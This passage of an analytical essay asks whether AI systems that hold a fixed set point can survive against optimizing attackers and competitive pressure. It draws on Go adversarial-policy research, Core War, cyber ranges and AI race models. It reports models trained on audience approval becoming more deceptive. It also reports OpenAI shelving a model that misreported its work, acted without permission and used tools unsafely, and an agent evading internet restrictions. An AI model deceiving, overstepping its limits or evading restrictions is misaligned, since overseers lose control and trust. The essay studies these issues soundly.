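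### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on the choices of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and learned from the versions that the audience preferred. They became better at winning and also less honest:

| Task | Gain | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
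| Winning votes | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Getting attention online | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The experiment shows that a restriction can weaken when the training reward doesn't depend on it, much as Wei Dai expected competition to weaken safer designs. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from dishonesty, since the models may also have learned to write better. It also doesn't show that a truthful competitor would go out of business, because the audience was another AI model and nobody lost money.

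### Why restraint paid in one contest and not the others

In *MemeEconomy*, every harmful choice risked an immediate penalty, and the risk was high enough that harmless choices brought higher rewards on average. In El and Zou's experiment, the audience chose a message and the models faced no penalty if it later turned out to be false. The hostile market maker also faced no penalty, and its reward increased with the damage it did.

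A penalty could reverse the result for the sales pitches. Suppose the whole 6.3 per cent increase in sales came from deception, and a regulator catches 5 per cent of deceptive sellers. A fine of more than 1.26 times a seller's ordinary sales would then make deception unprofitable. If profits are a small part of sales, a much smaller fine would be enough, because the seller gains only the profit on the extra sales.

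Repeat business could have the same effect without a regulator. Suppose each customer brings the same profit every year, and deception raises this year's profit by 6.3 per cent but makes some customers leave for good from next year. If the seller values each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's, a customer's future business is worth 19 times this year's profit from that customer. Deception then becomes unprofitable once more than 0.33 per cent of customers leave. If the seller values each year's income at only half of the previous year's, the threshold rises to 6.3 per cent. Honest maintainers should therefore do best in markets where customers return, find out when a seller has cheated them, and can buy elsewhere.

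The three experiments also differ in whether the agents learned from the reward. Sakib and colleagues didn't train their models on karma, and the models seem to have acted on a mistaken belief that edgy memes earn more of it. Training them on karma would probably have made them less harmful, since harmless memes earned about twice as much. The same kind of training made El and Zou's models less honest because their audience rewarded persuasion and nobody checked the facts. A water company would likewise learn different habits if the city tested its water every month than if the city compared prices once and signed a twenty-year contract.

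## Evidence from attack and defence

In the trading experiment, the hostile market maker took customers by offering them better prices, as an ordinary competitor might. An attacker can instead search for the situation that a system handles worst. Researchers have tested this kind of attack most thoroughly in the board game Go, with an optimizer as the defender. The defenders in network defence, air defence and the history of states are closer to maintainers, but it is harder to tell why their defences held or failed.

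### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches many possible continuations and favours those most likely to lead to a win, so within a game it is an optimizer.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by getting KataGo to end the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training this attacker took only 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new attacker against this version.

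The new attacker exploits a different weakness. It lets KataGo surround some of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

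The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only because of one specific flaw in how KataGo evaluates positions. Other top Go programs share this flaw, and human experts can exploit it without a computer's help.

Optimizers can therefore be easy to exploit too, as maintainers were said to be in the 2025 debate. During training, the attacker could consult a copy of KataGo any number of times, and KataGo never changed in response. A maintainer sold as a standard product would have the same two weaknesses. Its designers could avoid them by checking every position in advance, as in the game with the water store, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a city's computer network is also far too large to check.

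### Repairing KataGo

KataGo's developers began training it on examples of the trap in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested versions with this training and tried two further defences. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. They also built a new Go program around a *vision transformer*, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's original design caused the weakness.

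| Repair | Games lost to attacks used in training | Games lost to a new attack, 512 positions per move | Games lost to a new attack, 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trap | 0% | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% | 42% |
| New kind of network | – | – | 78% |

The last two columns show results for different attackers, and the 56 per cent was measured on a later version of KataGo than the 91 per cent. The attacker that won 91 per cent used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Most of the others used variations on the original trap. These variations look almost the same to a human player, but training KataGo on one did little to protect it from the next.

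Extra look-ahead stopped some attacks. One attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096. A maintainer might therefore use little computing power in normal conditions and much more when something looks unusual. But an attack like the original trap, which KataGo doesn't detect as unusual, wouldn't trigger the extra computation.

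Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, because new attacks kept working and each took a fraction of the computing power used to train the defender. Their figures are also somewhat encouraging for defenders, since finding attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a summary of the project, reports that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy.

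Both can be true because the defender learns to resist an attack only after seeing it. If a repair takes a day and each new attack works three times first, a Go server loses three games, but a waterworks could poison a city three times. Quick repairs therefore help most when a maintainer can survive the first few failures, for example by keeping a separate second reservoir. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while attackers are still learning to beat it, which none of the repairs they tested did.

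### Protecting a lead against KataGo

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect that lead until the end. His plan resembles a maintainer's, with "stay ahead" as the set point, while KataGo was an optimizer trying to overtake him.

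Shin lost the first game. He said KataGo's unusual second move made a month of preparation useless, although he thought the move might have been a slight mistake. He held his lead into the middle of the game, then lost it in a fight and resigned when nearly 29 points behind.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how Shin won the second game. KataGo opened with a long standard sequence that Shin knew, and he followed more than 50 moves of it without error. By then a quarter of the board was settled, which left fewer places where KataGo could surprise him. He later abandoned his plan and attacked a large group of KataGo's stones, after checking that he had enough time left. He won by 4.5 points.

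In the third game Shin concentrated on territory, and according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 per cent. He won by 11.5 points. He therefore gave up about 13 points of his head start in the second game and 7 in the third. He would have lost the second game if he had played the same moves with a head start of 10 points.

A weaker player can evidently hold a position against a stronger optimizer if the margin is large enough. But three games is a small sample, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with this handicap. A Go game also ends after a few hundred moves, whereas a waterworks has to hold its set point for decades. Shin also thought KataGo's unwillingness to take desperate risks when behind was a weakness, so an attacker willing to take them might have been harder to hold off.

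### Programs that evolve to destroy each other

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory. The warriors take turns running one instruction each, and the last one running wins. A warrior loses when it runs an invalid instruction that an opponent has planted in its path.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI (2026) used a language model to write warriors and improve them by trial and error. They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of the human-written warriors, 96 per cent lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior could beat or draw with only 28 per cent of them, because it had adapted too closely to one opponent.

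The researchers then ran the process in rounds, each time evolving a new warrior to beat all the previous winners at once. Over the rounds, the new warriors became steadily better against human warriors they had never faced. One of the strongest beat 80 per cent of them and drew with another 4 per cent.

The scoring rewarded attack as well as survival, so a warrior evolved on these scores is not a maintainer. With N warriors in a battle, N points are spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still alive at each moment share that moment's points. Two warriors that both survive to the end score 1 each. If one kills the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and its victim 0.5. With ten warriors, one that kills all the others halfway through scores 5.5, while all ten would score 1 each if they survived to the end.

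The test against unfamiliar human warriors was easier for maintainers because it counted draws as successes. In a battle between two warriors, one that survives at least as long as its opponent wins or draws, so a warrior that never attacked but could not be killed would have had a perfect result.

The best warriors were also good at surviving. They tended to use little of the memory and run many copies of their process at once, so an opponent had to stop every copy to kill them. A maintainer could use the same kind of redundancy without expanding its territory, for example by running its control software on several separate computers. It would still need a limit on how many copies it made.

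Continual adaptation worked better than adapting a design to a single opponent. But every warrior was a fixed program that couldn't learn during a battle. So a fixed design can do well against unfamiliar opponents if its designers have tested it against enough different ones. It does worse when opponents can study it, since each round's new warrior evolved specifically to beat the old ones.

The researchers also varied how many previous winners each new warrior had to face. When it faced only the latest winner, the results contained many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Facing up to ten previous winners reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent. A defender that forgets old attacks while preparing for the newest one is likely to lose to the old ones again.

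In *Import AI 440*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects the world to come to resemble Core War, with millions of AI agents competing in areas from computer security to the economy. Core War's warriors have no customers to serve, but they also lack much of what protects real defenders, such as police, allies and owners who might repair them after an attack.

### Staying inside the limits

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) comes closer to testing a maintainer. In its experiment, AI agents took turns revising programs that attacked a humanoid robot and programs that defended it. The defence checked whether the robot's position and orientation were plausible and whether readings had drifted too far, much as a maintainer would.

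Attackers responded with changes too small or too gradual to cross the limits. Defenders fixed specific failures, but later attacks targeted those fixes, and some kinds of attack remained unsolved.

Without any defence, the robot reached its goal in 10 of 40 runs under attack. With a defence, it did slightly worse, reaching its goal in 25 of 120. Ninety of those runs used attacks that had stopped the undefended robot, and the defended robot reached its goal in 11 of them. The other 30 used attacks that had not stopped the undefended robot, but the defended robot reached its goal in only 14. The defences caused no failures when there was no attack, so perhaps they interfered with the robot only during attacks. Some of the difference could also be due to chance.

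For a waterworks, these results suggest that narrow limits on individual readings are not enough. If an attacker can raise the chlorine slightly each day, every change will look normal. A maintainer would do better to compare readings that ought to agree, such as the chlorine level and the amount of chlorine the plant has used, because an attacker would then have to falsify both consistently.

### Attacks on undefended networks

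The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. One range represents a company's network. Breaking into it completely takes 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish both of AISI's ranges.

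These results don't test a maintainer, because the ranges had none. AISI notes that the ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and that a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. It concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. An unmonitored waterworks might well be such a system.

Suppose a defender has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and expelling the attacker at each of the 32 steps. The attacker's chance of avoiding expulsion throughout is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. An attacker that would succeed 60 per cent of the time without a defender would then succeed about 12 per cent of the time. If the defender's chance at each step were 10 per cent, the attacker would succeed about 2 per cent of the time.

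Long attacks therefore give even a mediocre defender many chances to stop them. But the attacker can try again, and an attack that works 12 per cent of the time has a more than 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The defender has to use each failed attack to close the route that the attacker took. A maintainer that only expelled intruders and returned to normal would waste what the failed attacks revealed.

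### Finding and repairing flaws automatically

The AI Cyber Challenge tested defensive software without attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the results, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in real software projects.

A system that finds and patches flaws works much like a maintainer with a set point of zero known flaws. The contest scored the teams against each other, however, so their designers had a reason to find as many flaws as possible. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' systems did the following between them:

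| | Flaws planted by the organizers | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 | 18 |
| Patches supplied | 43 | 11 |

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the number of planted flaws at 70, so the systems found 77 per cent and patched 61 per cent. DARPA's results page says they found 86 per cent and patched 68 per cent, which would fit a total of 63. It also says that systems found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that 12 of the 18 real flaws were in Java programs and 6 were in C programs. All 11 patches for real flaws were for Java.

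A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. For comparison, companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting one flaw. The finalists then looked for flaws in important software outside the contest and had found 83 by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

An attacker could run the same kind of tools. An attacker that found every flaw the teams found would have known of 54 planted flaws before any patching, and 11 of those would have remained unfixed afterwards. It might also have found some of the flaws that every team missed. One defender would probably do worse than all the teams combined, and an attacker may need only a single flaw. Automatic repair gives a maintainer an advantage mainly if the maintainer searches before attackers do and someone installs the patches promptly.

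The low price also helps a defender that doesn't want to grow. At $152 per successful task, a thousand tasks a year would cost a waterworks about $150,000, which it could afford without buying neighbouring waterworks. That might not be enough, since the attackers' tools are improving too.

### Air defence and the cost of interceptors

An air-defence battery is one of the closest military equivalents of a maintainer. It protects an area, fires when something hostile approaches, and otherwise waits. The government that owns it is rarely a pure maintainer, because it may also bomb the enemy's launch sites.

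Such defences can work very well. Israel's military said that it and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of the more than 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched in April 2024. That is the defender's own figure, and American, British, French and Jordanian forces all took part. A high interception rate can also give a false impression of safety, because a battery has only so many interceptors. Suppose it has 100 and fires one at each target, with a 95 per cent chance of a hit:

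| Targets in the attack | Expected number that get through |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 120 | 25 |
| 200 | 105 |

The battery stops 95 per cent of targets until it runs out of interceptors, then stops none. Firing two interceptors at each target would cut the expected number getting through an attack of 50 targets to about 0.1, but would empty the battery. An attacker can find this limit by sending cheap decoys.

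Cost determines how often the defender can refill the battery. A long-range attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while an American Patriot interceptor missile costs around $4 million. At $35,000 a drone, an attack by 100 drones costs $3.5 million, and stopping it with 100 Patriot missiles costs $400 million, or 114 times as much. The defender may still be right to fire if each drone would have destroyed something worth more than $4 million. But it spends far more than the attacker each time, and eventually it may have to let drones through.

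Cheaper interceptors can reverse this. If a small interceptor drone costs $5,000 and hits half the time, stopping an attack drone costs $10,000 on average, less than a third of what the attacker paid for it. The battery has the same aim in both cases, so whether it can sustain its defence depends only on its equipment. A maintainer that defends a network could face either situation, depending on how much it must spend on computing power to block an attack that costs the attacker a dollar.

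### States that only want to be safe

Political scientists have long debated whether a state can survive by seeking only security. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states' first concern is to keep their position, not to gain as much power as possible. On his view, maintaining is the sensible strategy because a state that gathers too much power alarms the others, and they combine against it.

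John Mearsheimer disagreed in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argued that a great power can't be sure what its rivals intend, or how strong they will be in 20 years, so it can't tell how much power is enough. Its safest course is to become so strong that nobody can threaten it. The argument that a capable maintainer has to become an optimizer is much the same, except that the threat comes from paperclip thieves instead of rival states.

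Mearsheimer's own examples give some support to Waltz. He counts five great powers that tried to dominate their region in modern times: Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the United States. Only the United States succeeded, and coalitions defeated the other four. Mearsheimer answers that regional dominance is worth the risk, since the United States became safer than any of its rivals.

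Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) gives the broadest evidence on survival. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the roughly 200 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, about a third died, and about three-quarters of those deaths were violent. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most vulnerable. Each rival may take over the buffer simply to stop the other from doing so, and the buffer can do little to prevent this, however peaceful it is.

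Since 1945, violent state death has almost stopped. Many small states that could never have matched a great power's army have survived, which is hard to explain if only power-seekers last. Fazal credits much of this to a rule against conquest that the United States has supported. Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in 1990, could not defend itself. It survived because a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out within seven months.

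Other factors may also explain the change, including nuclear weapons and the falling economic value of conquered land. The rule also protects less than it seems to. Fazal argues that powerful states now replace foreign governments instead of annexing their countries, so a state can continue to exist while losing control of what it does. Similarly, a waterworks could keep its name and its pumps after an attacker takes over the computer that chooses its set points. Russia's annexations of Ukrainian territory since 2014 have also put the rule itself in doubt.

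Fazal didn't sort states into security-seekers and power-seekers, so her data only partly settle the argument between Waltz and Mearsheimer. The data suggest that modest states can last for generations when a stronger state enforces the rules. But the strongest enforcer is the only state on Mearsheimer's list that succeeded in dominating its region. If AI maintainers needed similar protection, somebody would have to build or control a system powerful enough to provide it, and that system might have to be large even if it was a maintainer itself.

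States also grow much more slowly than software can. A defending state often has years to find allies while a rival arms itself, but an AI system whose rival doubles in strength every few months would have much less time.

### When a new attack is worth the trouble

In these cases, defenders did best when they knew the threats, could repair damage quickly and cheaply, and had someone to punish attackers. The same four things determine whether an attacker who wants money will bother. If a new attack costs A to find and works k times before the defender repairs the flaw, earning G each time, and the attacker has a chance q of paying a penalty F, then the attacker's expected profit is

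k·G − A − q·F

Suppose a new attack on waterworks costs $1 million to find, and each successful use extorts $300,000. If it works ten times, the attacker makes $2 million. If operators share what they learn and repair the flaw after three uses, the attacker loses $100,000. Punishment can also make the attack unprofitable, even without faster repairs, since a 10 per cent chance of a $25 million penalty turns the $2 million profit into an expected loss of $500,000. When operators know about more threats in advance, a new attack costs more to find because the attacker has to search harder.

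The defender also needs enough resources to keep defending. In the Go experiments, finding an attack took 18 times as many resources as learning to resist it, while a Patriot missile costs about 114 times as much as the drone in the example. A maintainer can stay small in the first situation, but in the second it has to keep raising money for as long as the attacks continue.

Better AI tools could make attacks cheaper to find. If the cost, A, falls from $1 million to $100,000, a single successful use earns the attacker a profit of $200,000, so even repairing the flaw immediately afterwards wouldn't discourage the attack. The waterworks then has to find the flaw first or rely on punishment, which only works if the attacker, or whoever owns the attacking system, has something to lose. An enemy state that wants to cut off the water might not care about profit.

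## Whether developers would choose maintainers voluntarily

Even a maintainer that could fend off every attacker would protect nobody unless a developer built it and customers bought it. A company has a selfish reason to build one when its gains from the safer design exceed the safety tax. The gains may include fewer failures, more trusting customers and lower legal costs. The tax includes any competitive advantage the company loses to rivals that don't use the safer design, so each company's choice depends on what the others do.

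### The decision for one company

Suppose a company that sells control systems to waterworks is choosing between a profit optimizer and a maintainer. All its rivals sell optimizers. Switching to the maintainer would change its yearly results as follows:

| Effect of switching | Millions a year |
|---|---|
| Fewer failures to repair | +1 |
| Extra sales to cautious customers | +1 |
| Chance of a disaster falls from 3 to 1 per cent, when the company would have to pay 50 million | +1 |
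| Lower prices, because the system saves customers less money | −2 |
| Extra 5 per cent chance of losing a market worth 40 million to a rival | −2 |
| Total | −1 |

The company keeps the optimizer. If every company switched together, none would lose business to the others, and each would be 1 million a year better off. But any one of them could then gain 1 million by switching back alone. It would give up gains worth 3 million, but it would recover the 2 million in prices and expect to take 2 million of business from the others.

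### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition like this could push developers to reduce safety when only the first to finish wins. In the model, n teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

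A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If e is 1, a team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. For the choice between designs, s could stand for how strictly a team keeps to a maintainer.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, all the teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which costs ε/n. The two effects balance when

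s = µ/(e·n)

or the teams choose complete safety if this is more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they would seldom win otherwise, so they have little to lose by making their own AI more dangerous. With two teams and full enmity, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25.

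If every team knows every team's capability, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, whereas staying behind is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking is therefore better for the runner-up whenever s is above Δ/e, and the leader prevents it by lowering its own safety to Δ/e. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety to 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

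The formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters less (µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely when there is more enmity between teams and when skill matters less. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

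The surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing has to treat itself as average. But a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. AI companies publish their models' test scores, so the real race may be closest to the last column.

The model suits a race for one decisive invention better than it suits the sale of control systems to hundreds of cities, where a company that loses one contract can bid for the next. It also assumes that teams judge their own risks correctly, and overconfident teams would probably cut safety further.

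### When safe development spreads

Companies may also copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with pairs of companies racing over many rounds. An unsafe company works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. A safe company pays a small extra cost each round. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything the companies earn on the way.

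Two safe companies share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they reach it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Companies are therefore better off if all of them are safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

Safe development needs a higher risk than this to spread by imitation. Suppose a company meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize and half the prize, which is three times as much before allowing for speed and setbacks. Safety then does better only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

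p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Between these two levels of risk, companies would all be better off with safe development but copy unsafe development instead:

| Speed of unsafe work compared with safe work | Safety is better for all above a risk of | Safety spreads above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9% | 70% |
| 1.5 times | 33% | 78% |
| 2 times | 50% | 83% |

On these figures, a low safety tax may not be enough. Reducing the unsafe company's speed advantage from 50 to 10 per cent lowers the risk level at which safety spreads only from 78 to 70 per cent, because even a narrow lead wins the whole prize in a short race.

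In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize. Han and colleagues found that when the risk of a setback was 60 per cent, unsafe companies took over in short races, but safe companies did better in long ones, as did companies that began safely and then copied their rival's last move. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, a 2020 paper that extends the model to companies with unequal influence, notes that the chance of being caught matters in long races much as the chance of a setback does in short ones. Supplying waterworks looks more like a long race, since customers pay every year and can inspect what they bought.

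### People in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned slightly more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

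The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared them. A winner could then lose everything it had earned to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The rules made a little corner-cutting very tempting. These are a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length, against a rival who always chooses Safe:

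| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Always choosing Unsafe was a terrible strategy at the highest risk level, but a single Unsafe choice could still win the race. A company that had promised to build maintainers might face the same pressure to loosen one set point slightly just before an important contract.

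Participants chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of rounds when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that the risk they took in a separate gamble would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

They then searched the data for other patterns. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often after both players had chosen Safe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices.

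Another weakness in the comparison between risk levels is that the researchers added the 10 per cent risk group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent risk group. People playing for a few pounds also differ from company boards with shareholders and lawyers. The experiment makes it plausible that developers respond more to a rival's recklessness than to their own risk, but it can't show how strongly a real company would respond.

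### Limits that companies already accept

Companies that use AI agents give up some capability in exchange for control. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Among the 86 systems in their main results, all in use or on trial, 68 per cent carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. More than nine in ten served people rather than other software, and the interviewed teams often had an expert check the agent's output.

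The teams wanted predictable agents because reliability was their biggest problem. Only 12 per cent of respondents said they used agents to reduce risk, compared with 80 per cent who wanted higher productivity. Customers may therefore reward a predictable maintainer even if they have never heard of the dangers of optimizers. But the sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events about agents, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general.

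A limit on steps controls how long an agent acts without a check, but it doesn't make the agent a maintainer. Suppose the profit-maximizing waterworks system has to ask an engineer for permission after every ten actions. If the engineer keeps approving, the system keeps looking for more profit. A maintainer might take forty actions to repair a burst main and then none for a week, because it has no reason to act while the waterworks is at its set point.

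Companies may also relax their limits as agents improve. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes the limits partly to models that weren't yet reliable enough for long independent work. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, an agent completes ten steps without an error about 60 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent, it completes a hundred steps without an error about as often. A company that chose its limit for reliability alone would then have little reason to keep it at ten steps.

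Buyers have limited influence over the design of the underlying model. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent of systems used existing models without further training, and 17 of the 20 teams they interviewed used proprietary models. These buyers can cap the number of steps or write a set point into the instructions, but the laboratory has already decided what to reward in training. The small models in *BioBlue* drifted away from set points that were given only in their instructions, so a buyer who wants a dependable maintainer may need a laboratory to train one.

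### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, partly because the model went beyond its limits. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. According to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

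The model had also become less "lazy", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and getting it to persist when it meets difficulties. This would be an obstacle for maintainers too, because training one to stop might also teach it to give up on hard repairs. OpenAI has not established that training for persistence caused the other problems. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the company plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

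The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a commercial loss to keep an agent within its limits. It came the day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, where the company has often launched products. It also followed a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems, so another incident could have damaged trust in OpenAI and exposed it to legal trouble more than usual. However, OpenAI wanted a better-behaved agent, and nothing in its plans for more capable successors suggests that it wanted one that would stop at a set level of success.

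### Why laboratories keep building optimizers

Developers can often score results automatically, as DeepSeek did with mathematics answers, but restraint is harder to score. If a model writes a program, automatic tests can show whether the program works, but not whether the model also changed a setting without being asked. To reward the model for leaving things alone, its developers would have to check everything it could have altered. This is less of a problem for a maintainer with a few measured targets than for a general assistant that works in thousands of environments.

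The laboratories also want agents for jobs in which no amount of progress is obviously enough. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could stop after each assignment, but the company wants ever better models and would soon give it another.

Competition can also weaken a company's voluntary promises. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race behaves similarly, because it can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

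Companies sometimes pause training unilaterally. Mint reports that OpenAI did so with its most capable models in September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. But a company gives up less by pausing temporarily after an incident than by permanently changing its design, since it can resume once it has fixed the fault. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces ratings from the summer of 2025 in which none of the seven companies assessed scored above a D for its plans to manage extreme risks from future AI. These ratings suggest that long-term safety was not then a strong enough motive for a company to adopt an unfamiliar design.

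### Who builds the alternatives

The best-known proposal for advanced AI that isn't an agent came mostly from universities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The co-authors worked at the Mila research institute in Montreal and at universities in Canada, the United States and Britain. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that relies on donations, to develop the idea.

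Scientist AI isn't a maintainer, because it doesn't keep any process steady. If asked about the waterworks, it might estimate a 30 per cent chance that a main will burst this week, but someone else would have to turn the valves. Still, its history suggests that people outside the leading companies may have to pay for early work on alternatives. Bengio and colleagues write that those companies are concentrating on general agents, and appeal to developers and policymakers to choose a safer path.

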